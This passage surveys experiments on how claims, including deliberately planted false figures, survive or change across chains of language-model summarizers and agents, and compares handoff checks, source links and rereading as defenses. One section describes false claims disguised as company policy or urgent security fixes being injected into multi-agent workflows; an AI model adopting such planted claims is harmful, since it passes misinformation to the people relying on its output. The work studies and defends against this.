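For the strong model, the format mostly affected token use. Strict prose preserved every fact with 143 tokens per message, while fixed fields preserved 99.8 percent with 194. The model also used about 139 hidden reasoning tokens for strict prose and 574 for fixed fields, so fixed fields used almost three times as many tokens in total.

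All of Zeng's stages had instructions to pass on everything. In a chain that has to shorten the text, fixed fields would also affect what the summarizer keeps. If every summary of a bridge repair has to include a "cost" field, the cost will rarely drop out, whether or not the figure is correct.

### Claims with their sources attached

Cao and Dou repeated their five-stage chains of unsupported claims with a structured message format. Each model received and returned a record with separate entries for the claim, its source, the evidence, its handoff history and its support status.

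| Chain | Still equivalent to the original claim after stage 5 | Still contains the original claim, with or without additions |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, plain text | 62.7 percent | 77.3 percent |
| One model throughout, structured record | 97.0 percent | 97.4 percent |
| Five different models, plain text | 31.3 percent | 60.3 percent |
| Five different models, structured record | 95.7 percent | 96.4 percent |

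Cao and Dou count this as a success because they wanted to stop claims from changing. But the record also made unsupported claims much more likely to reach the end of the chain, which is a failure for someone who wants those claims to disappear. The reader benefits only if the note that a claim is unsupported arrives with the claim and somebody acts on the note.

The note usually arrived. In chains that used a single model, 91.5 percent of the final records had all their entries intact. In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, returned a complete record only 64.6 percent of the time. The fifth, Granite 3.3 8B, scored 99.9 percent, but that score compares its output with the record it received, so it isn't the share of records that stayed intact through the whole chain.

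The structured version in this experiment added both separate entries and information about sources. A model can copy a claim that has its own entry, so much of the stability may come from the layout rather than the source information.

When the mixed chain used plain text, most of the damage to claims came at one step. The share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.3 percent after Llama to 41.6 percent after Mistral. The models always ran in the same order, so the cause could be Mistral itself, the text it received or the mixture of models. The result therefore doesn't establish that combining different models harms a claim. Of the final outputs, 20.7 percent contradicted the original claim, but these can't be counted as corrections because nobody knew whether the claims were false and the models had no new evidence.

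### Thirty rewrites in character

Zeng's strict prose differs from free prose by a single instruction, and with it the weak model's sixth message kept about 11 points more of the facts. Making the strong model first explain which part of the briefing was most urgent had less effect. It used 24 to 53 percent more tokens, but its accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

An instruction can also tell a model to emphasize some content and leave out the rest. Maurya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ten news articles in 30-step chains as each of 21 personas, which are short descriptions of who it should write as. Their misinformation index is the number of questions, out of ten, that a rewrite no longer answers correctly, averaged over all the rewrites in a chain.

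The young parent had the worst average, 5.48. The conservative religious leader, lifestyle influencer, environmentalist and left-wing partisan came next, all above 3. The politically neutral news agency did best, followed by the technology expert, investigative journalist and medical expert, all below 2.

The prompts explain much of this ranking. The young parent had to highlight anything about child development and remove or play down anything unsuitable for children, so an article about AI policy was unlikely to stay intact. The neutral news agency had to be accurate and balanced.

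Other results would be odd if the index measured falsehood. One persona, instructed to replace difficult terms with its own interpretation of them even if that was wrong, ranked among the least distorting. The sensationalist news agency, instructed to exaggerate, scored between 2 and 3, well below the young parent.

The questions are probably the reason, because they have yes-or-no answers and most of them don't ask for a number. One asks whether murders declined significantly, so a rewrite that changed the decline from 11.6 to 40 percent would pass. Others ask for speculation, such as whether rumors could arise about cancer treatments, and their answers hardly depend on what the article says. The index therefore mostly measures whether a rewrite still covers the same topics.

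The score may also be unreliable from one rewrite to the next. In some chains with mixed personas, it rose to 5 and then fell back to 1 or 0. Each stage saw only the previous rewrite, so a model could have restored a fact missing from that rewrite only by guessing it. At least part of this rise and fall is probably noise from the grader.

Chains with mixed personas did much worse than chains with one persona. The average index was above 3 in 85 percent of the mixed chains and 31 percent of the others. Maurya and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions between the personas, but it could also arise without interactions, because losses multiply over successive rewrites. Suppose a careful persona keeps 99 percent of the facts at each rewrite and a careless one keeps 80 percent. After 30 rewrites, a chain of careful personas has 74 percent of the facts left and a chain of careless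 ones has almost none, an average of 37 percent. A chain with 15 rewrites by each has only 3 percent left, because the careful personas can't restore what the careless ones have removed.

Nobody planted a false claim in the experiment, so it shows how true content is lost. Its implications for false claims depend on their subject. A lifestyle influencer would probably drop the cost of the Mill Lane repair whether it was right or wrong. A sensationalist would keep the figure of 6.8 million dollars and emphasize it. The medical and technology experts had instructions to correct errors in their fields, but an expert without the county's report couldn't correct that figure.

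### Summaries written from the full record

Source access differs from the other choices because it gives a stage something to compare a claim with. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the effect of source access when agents must learn something and pass it on. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns playing a game, once each, and each left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

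In the basic chain, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own attempt. In a second version, the writer could also read the complete record of all earlier attempts, but the next player still received only 300 characters. A third version had one agent play all eight times and remember everything. These are GPT-6.1-sol's average scores over the last four attempts, out of a maximum of 5:

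| Version | The ten games with the largest losses | All 56 games |
|---|---|---|
| Each note written from the last note | 1.65 | 3.77 |
| Each note written from the full record | 3.47 | 4.16 |
| One agent that remembers everything | 4.24 | 4.41 |

Access to the record closed 70 percent of the gap in the ten hardest-hit games and about 61 percent across all games. So most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and less came from the length limit.

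Changing the instructions did not have the same effect. On the same ten games, the score was 1.98 when the writer had to revise the inherited note and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that a later player can interpret.

The rules of each game are known, so the notes also show that correct content survived more often than false content. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the notes, 89 percent of correctly stated rules were also correct in the next note, while 60 percent of wrongly stated rules were repeated with the same error and 16 percent were corrected. For GPT-6-astra, 87 percent of correct rules and 49 percent of wrong ones carried over. At GPT-6.1-sol's rates, a correct rule would last three handoffs about 70 percent of the time and a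 wrong one about 22 percent.

In Zeng's relay, true and false names lasted about equally long. In the games, false claims probably lasted less long than true ones because every player had some evidence of its own, and a wrong rule can fail when a player acts on it. Even one attempt at a game seems to be enough to have this effect. But the false claims in the games were the agents' own mistakes, and some may have been vague guesses that a later writer would have dropped anyway.

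This kind of trial and error isn't available for long documents, but a summarizer can still return to the source. Ou and Lapata compared three ways of doing this when a model merges the summaries of a document's sections. The model can replace the summaries with relevant source passages, use the passages as evidence to refine the summaries, or link the summaries to the passages with citations. In tests of Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, adding source material consistently gave better results than merging the summaries alone. Refining tended to work best when the passages came from an extractive summarizer, which selects sentences from the source without rewording them.

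### When a model has the evidence and follows the message

Supplying evidence to one chosen agent raised accuracy in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, but a model that has the right evidence doesn't always use it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff. A first agent drafted an answer, and a second received the draft along with its own evidence, such as the paragraphs that contained the answer. The researchers ran each question with and without the draft, using five receiving models and five sets of questions, four about texts and one about database queries.

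The receivers could answer 2,667 of these questions correctly from the evidence alone. When they also saw the draft, they got 297 of them wrong, or 11.1 percent. The rate reached 32 percent for the worst combination of model and question set. The average understates how often a false draft misleads the receiver, because many of the 2,667 drafts were correct and gave the receiver no reason to change its answer. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the answers that changed from right to wrong, and in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

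Explicitly telling the receiver to prioritize the evidence did not reduce the errors, and presenting the draft as the output of an unverified tool made no detectable difference. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft didn't prevent the errors either. Two people read the reasoning of the two stronger models where they made these errors, and found that the models had usually cited the right evidence but still given the draft's answer.

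The drafts also helped receivers answer questions that they would have got wrong alone. These gains nearly offset the losses, so the drafts changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points, and the true effect could be zero. Removing every draft would be a poor solution, because accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points on questions where the removed draft was right.

So in the bridge chain, a summarizer with the county's report in its input might still write 6.8 million dollars if that figure is in the previous summary. The rate of 11.1 percent doesn't carry over, because a summarizer can leave out a disputed figure, unlike an agent answering a question. The evidence in the experiment was also ideal, so a summarizer that has to find one line about the cost in a long report may do worse.

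### A slanted judgment and its reasons

Hsu and colleagues had three models judge in turn whether Taiwanese officials should lose office, and varied which of the models saw ten slanted comments. All three always had the same official evidence, Wikipedia articles and the officials' Facebook posts. When only the first model saw the comments, the shift in judgment fell from 0.171 at the first model to 0.078 at the third, on the scale from −1 to 1. When all three saw them, the average shift across the second and third models was 0.032 larger, an increase of about a third.

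Hsu and colleagues measured how far later models returned to their own reading of the evidence by comparing each judgment with the one the model reached from the evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the model received a judgment that differed from its own. It changed the inherited judgment in 42 percent of these cases and returned fully to its own in 22 percent. On average, it moved 24 percent of the way from the inherited judgment to its own. A model whose own judgment was −0.33 and that received +0.33 would therefore end up at about +0.17 on average.

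Corrections were larger when the disagreement was larger, but not in proportion. The average correction was 0.128 when the disagreement was one step on the seven-point scale, and 0.222, about 70 percent more, when it was three steps or more. A model also repeated the inherited judgment more often when it came from a copy of itself (76 percent) than when it came from a different model (53 percent). This suggests that chains that mix different models should resist slanted input better, but the difference between mixed and uniform chains in the final results was small enough to be due to chance.

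Most of the influence came from the written reasons. When each model passed on both its judgment and its reason, the later models ended up 0.097 away from their own conclusions. The distance was 0.067 with the reason alone and 0.021 with only the judgment and a confidence score. A written reason can also reveal which side the model took, so the result doesn't prove that the arguments themselves persuaded the later models.

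A judge model compared the reasons with the ten comments and found a restated claim in only 4.9 percent of those from models that had seen the comments. It didn't count agreement with a comment or points that the official evidence already supported. The judgments accompanying the other 95.1 percent had still moved by 0.147 on average. These reasons were more negative in tone than those written without the comments, which may be how the influence was passed on. Anyone searching this chain for the injected claims would have found almost none and might have concluded that the comments had no effect.

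These results measure a stance on whether an official should lose office, a question with no agreed right answer. A stance can also shift by a fraction, but a summarizer that has both 4.2 and 6.8 million dollars in its input is unlikely to report 5.5 million. The decline from 0.171 to 0.078 therefore can't be read as a 46 percent survival rate for a false figure. The finding that a stage with its own evidence may correct only part of what it inherits probably does apply to factual claims.

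### When generated articles become sources

Source access helps less when the sources come from earlier model calls, as in the five-round writing experiment by Yi Liu (not Yibo Liu). In each round, two model calls used twelve pieces of text to write short articles about an event. Six of the texts gave a false version of one detail, two gave the correct version, and two gave background that both versions shared. From the third round on, the other two were either the previous round's articles or texts from outside.

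The simulation covered twelve facts and four models, which makes 96 final articles for each version:

| What the final articles contained | Texts from outside | Reused articles |
|---|---|---|
| The complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| The complete false claim, not rejected | 70 | 74 |
| An endorsement of the false claim | 22 | 14 |
| The correct version, endorsed | 25 | 22 |

The rise in presence is clearly more than chance, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The fall in endorsement could be due to chance, because its interval runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3. Presence also rose and endorsement also fell under a second judge model.

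Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Kimi-K2.6 accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the complete false claim, and its endorsements fell from eight to two. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the false claim in all 24 of its articles under both conditions, and its endorsements rose from three to six.

A false claim can become more common while fewer writers support it. In one example, NASA held a press briefing in Washington, but the false version placed it in Houston. With texts from outside, six of the eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. With reused articles, all eight mentioned it and none endorsed it, because the writers had presented the location as disputed, with some accounts placing the briefing in Houston and others in Washington.

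In other experiments, attributions tended to disappear as models rewrote a text. They may have lasted here because the writers kept receiving conflicting accounts and so wrote "some posts say". In a chain that starts from a single report, summarizers don't receive conflicting accounts that would prompt them to mention who made a claim.

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from the reused articles would keep the false claim out of new ones. For example, one edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the rest of the passage alone. Two models then wrote new articles from the edited and unedited versions, in two runs of 48 articles per condition. The edits had no visible effect: the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 and 36 articles with the original text and in 36 both times with the edited text. One article written from an edited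 version again reported that most posts placed the briefing in Houston.

The writers could easily recover the false location because half of their twelve inputs still stated it. The edits also covered only some of the reused articles, since many did not qualify. In a chain where each stage receives only the last message, the same edit would have removed the only copy of the false location, and a later stage could have restored it only by guessing.

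## Where checks between stages work and what they cost

An experimenter who knows which claim is false can easily delete it, but in a working chain a person or program has to find it first. A handoff check is a step between two stages meant to find false claims. It needs a reference more reliable than the text, a rule for deciding whether a claim matches the reference, and a way to get the correction into the next stage's output. Without a way to make the correction, a check can warn someone, but the false claim stays in the text.

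### The bridge chain after stage 1 and after stage 4

Suppose the reference is the county's original report, and a program flags any number in a summary that isn't within 2 percent of a number in the report. After stage 1, the altered summary gives a cost of 6.8 million dollars. The report contains no number that close, so the program flags it. To correct it, the program has to identify the cost of 4.2 million, not the budget of 4 million, as the right replacement. Stage 2 then receives a correct summary.

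After stage 4, the same program checks the sentence "Repairs to Mill Lane bridge went far over budget, and council members want a review." The sentence contains no numbers, so the program flags nothing. A model with the county's report could compute the true overrun of 5 percent and flag the word "far", though two judges might disagree about whether 5 percent is far over budget.

After stage 3, the program would flag "70 percent over budget", but it would also flag a correct "5 percent over budget", because the report gives no percentage.

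The tolerance matters too. A false cost of 4.28 million would pass, although it raises the overrun from 5 to 7 percent.

### Three versions of a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar compared early and late checks in their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. As before, they inserted 346 altered figures into the text right after the researcher's stage. One version had no checks. Another had a check after the reviewer, which could detect errors but not correct them. The third had a check at each of the three handoffs, which marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use corrected ones. All the checks used the same number-matching program, with a tolerance of 2 percent.

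| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7 percent | 58.4 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6 percent | 26.3 percent | 54.0 percent |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6 percent | 20.0 percent | 68.6 percent |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checks at every handoff clearly helped, and they added just 0.9 seconds or so in total, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for each agent's model call. Only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

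Removing a wrong figure was easier than restoring the right one. In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7 percent), the wrong value disappeared but the correct one didn't take its place. If no figure counts as both surviving and corrected, 29.8 percent of the figures were missing from the final reports, compared with 12.7 percent without checks.

Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality rating. The rating measured internal consistency without access to the source, so a smooth report built on a wrong figure could score well. Much of the drop could also be random variation between runs. Reports with checks at every handoff scored 0.23 points below those with no check, but reports with an end check scored 0.28 points above those with no check, even though the end check couldn't change the reports.

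### Whether timing made the difference

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. Their experiment can't establish this, because the end check not only came late but also couldn't correct errors. Even if it had detected every error, about 60 percent of the altered figures would still have reached the reader.

An end check that could correct the text might have done much better. In the first experiment on this pipeline, a similar program still flagged about two thirds of the errors in the reviewer's text.

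The experiment also favored the first check because every error entered just before it. The comparison left out errors that the analyst or writer might introduce. In the first experiment, the program's reference material also included the researcher's unaltered output. If the checks in this experiment used the same material, the first check compared the altered text with a clean copy, which a working pipeline wouldn't have.

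A fair comparison would use the same program, reference and power to correct at each position:

| Position of the check | Survival if it can only flag | Survival if it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 only | Not tested | Not tested |
| At every handoff | Not tested | 16.2 percent |
| After stage 4 only | 58.4 percent | Not tested |

The comparison should include some errors that enter at later stages. It should also count false claims derived from the errors and true figures that are lost. Correcting a finished report would probably take another model call, and the cost should include that call.

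### Why the product formula gives 10.6 percent

The three checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the altered figures. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as the chances that an error escapes each check, and multiply them to predict survival:

0.246 · 0.483 · 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured rate was 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap to figures that the program failed to recognize after they were rounded or converted to other units, but the catch rates already include those misses.

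The formula is correct only if each rate covers just the errors that the earlier checks missed. The published margins of error fit a different reading, in which all three rates are shares of the same 346 figures. The first check caught 261 of them, and the second and third together caught only five more, presumably because a program that can't recognize a figure once will usually fail again. That leaves 80 figures, or 23.1 percent, that passed all three checks, more than twice as many as the formula predicts.

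Survival was lower than 23.1 percent because the agents also dropped or corrected figures that no check had caught. If the 80 missed figures survived at the 60.7 percent rate measured without checks, the survivors would make up 14.0 percent of the original 346. The remaining two percentage points could be figures that a check caught but the agents kept.

A check's miss rate therefore isn't a stage's retention rate, because a stage can drop or correct a claim that the check failed to flag. A pipeline without checks misses every error at every handoff, so the formula would predict 100 percent survival, but 39.3 percent of the altered figures disappeared. Survival across one handoff depends on three quantities:

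survival = m · r + (1 − m) · q

Here m is the check's miss rate, r is the retention rate for claims it missed, and q is the retention rate for claims it flagged. Using the product formula means assuming that r is 1 and q is 0.

At the first handoff, q was nowhere near 0. The share of altered figures still present after each stage shows this:

| Text | No checks | Checks at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
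| Researcher | 96.8 percent | 96.8 percent |
| Analyst | 92.2 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Writer | 65.9 percent | 24.6 percent |
| Reviewer | 60.7 percent | 16.2 percent |

The analyst's text still contained 243 altered figures. The first check had missed at most 85 of these, so the analyst must have kept at least 158 that it had flagged. Some of these may have been harmless mentions, such as "63.1 billion, corrected from 71.2 billion". The number of altered figures fell most steeply at the writer's stage, after the second check had flagged mostly the same figures as the first.

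Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first check and call the third economically unjustified. That advice makes sense if checks are useful only for finding new errors. Based on these figures, repeating a correction also seems to help, but measuring how much would require testing a version with only the first check.

### How often to check

A check that uses a model costs tokens whether or not it finds anything. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of checking every k steps and redoing the whole segment whenever the check finds an error:

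T(k) = (n / k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Here n is the number of stages, ε is the probability of an error at each stage, and c is the number of model calls equivalent to one check. For 12 stages with a 5 percent error rate and c = 1, the total is 25.3 calls with a check after every stage, 18.4 with a check after every fourth stage, and 24.1 with one check at the end. If c = 0.1, checking after every stage gives the lowest total, 13.9 calls.

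The formula assumes that a check catches every error in the segment. Real checks are worse at catching errors that have changed form, which is a reason to check sooner than the formula suggests.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) adds that a check on a stage's input can remove only inherited errors. In its model, such a check is worth its cost κ, compared with no check, if

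κ ≤ λ · (1 − g) · μ · ρ

where λ is the cost of a corrupted output, g is the probability that the stage makes an error of its own, μ is the probability that its input is already corrupted, and ρ is the share of corrupted inputs that the check repairs. If an error costs 100 dollars, g is 5 percent, μ is 10 percent and ρ is 75 percent, a check is worth up to about 7 dollars. Even perfect checks on every input would leave 5 percent of the outputs wrong, because the last stage can still make its own mistakes.

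### Tracking single claims across agents

Matching numbers doesn't work for a claim that contains none, such as "the council has approved the contract". *From Spark to Fire* presents a defense that can check such claims. A program between the agents splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of earlier claims. The graph records where each claim came from, which claims support or contradict it, and whether the program has confirmed it.

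The program passes a new claim if it follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its author with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through. It treats all other claims as uncertain. The fast setting forwards them with a warning label, the strict setting looks up evidence for each one, and the balanced setting looks up evidence only for claims from influential agents, such as summarizers.

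The researchers planted false claims in tasks that involved data analysis, mathematics and looking up facts. They inserted some claims plainly and disguised others as company policy or an urgent security fix. In the two chain workflows without a defense, the disguised claims reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task. Plain insertions usually failed, though in one combination of workflow and task they succeeded 47 percent of the time.

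| Defense | Runs that kept the false claim out | Tokens per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 percent | 13,212 | 101 seconds |
| Fast setting | 89 percent | 20,789 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced setting | 93 percent | 30,947 | 179 seconds |
| Strict setting | 94 percent | 56,314 | 215 seconds |

Self-review kept out about 85 percent of the plain insertions but only about 6 percent of the disguised claims. The strict setting kept out over 90 percent of both.

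Another test removed parts of the strict defense one at a time. With no defense, 2.2 percent of runs kept the false claim out. A version that checked every message and detected false claims but couldn't block them kept the false claim out in only 3.1 percent. This is better evidence about the power to correct than Singh and Pawar's comparison, and it suggests that early detection barely helps if the program can't act on it. A version that blocked whole messages instead of single claims kept the false claim out in 40 percent of runs.

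Blocking too much can also keep the system from finishing its task. AGrail, an existing safety filter that replaces an unsafe message with a placeholder, kept the false claim out in about 79 percent of runs, but only about 11 percent of runs finished the task safely. With the strict setting, about 93 percent of runs finished it safely.

Only two of the six workflows in *From Spark to Fire* are chains, and their agents can also read earlier outputs, so the results don't directly measure a chain in which each summarizer sees only the last message. In two other workflows, a coordinator exchanges messages with workers, and in the last two, all the agents share one conversation. The defense was tested on one workflow of each type. Its strict setting kept the false claim out of 98 percent of runs in the chain and 85 percent in the coordinator workflow.

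The paper also reports more "polluted rounds" when the intervention comes later, with 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the erroneous material produced before the intervention, so it rises almost by definition and doesn't show that late corrections fail.

A graph of confirmed claims can block corrections. If the program confirmed the false bridge cost, it would treat a later message with the true cost as a contradiction and send it back.

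### What source links add

A source link attaches each claim to the passage or document it came from. The structured records in Cao and Dou's five-stage chains included such links, and the records helped unsupported claims survive unchanged. In chains that used one model throughout, they also reduced unsupported additions from 31.1 to 2.1 percent of the factual units in the final text. But the records didn't verify any claims. Although the prompt asked every model for a "verified summary", no stage had new evidence to verify it with.

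A link helps when a person or program follows it and checks that the source supports the claim. Checking becomes difficult when the claim changes form. For example, "70 percent over budget" would need links to both the cost and the budget, along with the calculation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, says that reliably tracing claims through paraphrases and summaries is an open problem, and that a citation alone is not enough.

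Min and Chen turned source links into an automatic check for agents that summarize their own history. After each summary, a judge model estimates whether each entry has a source in the agent's tool results or the previous summary, and a program deletes entries that don't. In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log but said they hadn't meditated today. The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line in two of three runs. With the check, the agent correctly set the habit to "no" in all three runs.

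Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The judge cost less than 0.2 cents per task, and the shorter summaries reduced the agent's and summarizer's token use by 1.3 to 8.0 percent. But when the summarizing model judged its own entries, reliability was lower than with unchecked summaries in three of the four combinations.

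The check tests where an entry came from, which had little relation to whether the entry was true. Entries with a source were correct 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for entries without one. Because the previous summary counts as a source, a false claim that passes once can support itself at the next check.

### Returning to the source late in the chain

A late stage can reread the source while it writes. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. When the model merged partial summaries with help from source passages, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent without the passages. Both percentages are possible with as few as 22 claims per summary, in which case the difference is only three claims. Replacing the partial summaries with source passages lowered the share of correct claims to 48.8 percent, so more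 source text didn't automatically help. The passages also make each merging call longer and therefore more expensive.

Rereading only what seems relevant takes less computation. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) had coding agents carry a short description of their current understanding, with links to the full record of earlier actions and results. When a test failed or an agent reopened finished work, a program retrieved the related evidence from that record. On 150 programming tasks, this method had a success rate of 86.9 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for a version that retrieved evidence only for current work. The two versions used almost the same number of tokens.

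A summarizer chain usually has no equivalent of a failed software test. If a summary gives the wrong cost for a bridge, nothing crashes, so nothing would prompt a late stage to look up the figure.

A check can instead start from points on which two summaries disagree. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), an agent receives two independent summaries of a company's financial disclosure and searches the disclosure to check the points on which they differ. It has to make at least four such checks before choosing the summary with the lower risk of overclaiming. The agent doesn't have to reread the whole disclosure, but it must choose one of the summaries and can't correct it. If both summaries contain the same error, the agent has no disagreement to prompt a check.

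Rereading doesn't guarantee correction either, since models with their own evidence may move only part of the way back from an inherited judgment.

### Errors already in the source

The options have different requirements and blind spots:

| Option | What it requires | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at early handoffs | A reliable reference at each one, and later stages that adopt the corrections | Errors that enter after the last check, and claims that the matching rule can't recognize |
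| End check with power to correct | The original source, and usually another model call to revise the text | Vague claims, derived claims whose basis is gone, and omissions it doesn't look for |
| Source links for single claims | Records that every stage preserves, and someone to follow them | Claims whose source exists but doesn't support them |
| Rereading at late stages | Access to the source, longer inputs and some way to find the relevant passage | Errors about passages that the model doesn't reread, or that it rereads but ignores |

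All four also miss errors in the source. If the county had misprinted the cost as 6.8 million dollars, an early check would pass the figure, a source link would lead to it, and rereading the report would confirm it. If one stage happened to write the true cost, a check against the report would replace it with the false one.

Only outside evidence can expose such an error. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a final check that compares a news summary with both the original article and outside evidence. If the summary fails, a model plans corrections for the doubtful claims and rewrites the summary with as few changes as possible, for up to three rounds. In the worst case, this takes tens of model calls per summary, though most summaries that pass need only one or two rounds.

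Outside evidence helps only if it is independent of the source. A search on the Mill Lane repair might find only local news articles based on the county's report. Their agreement with the report would not be evidence that the cost was right.
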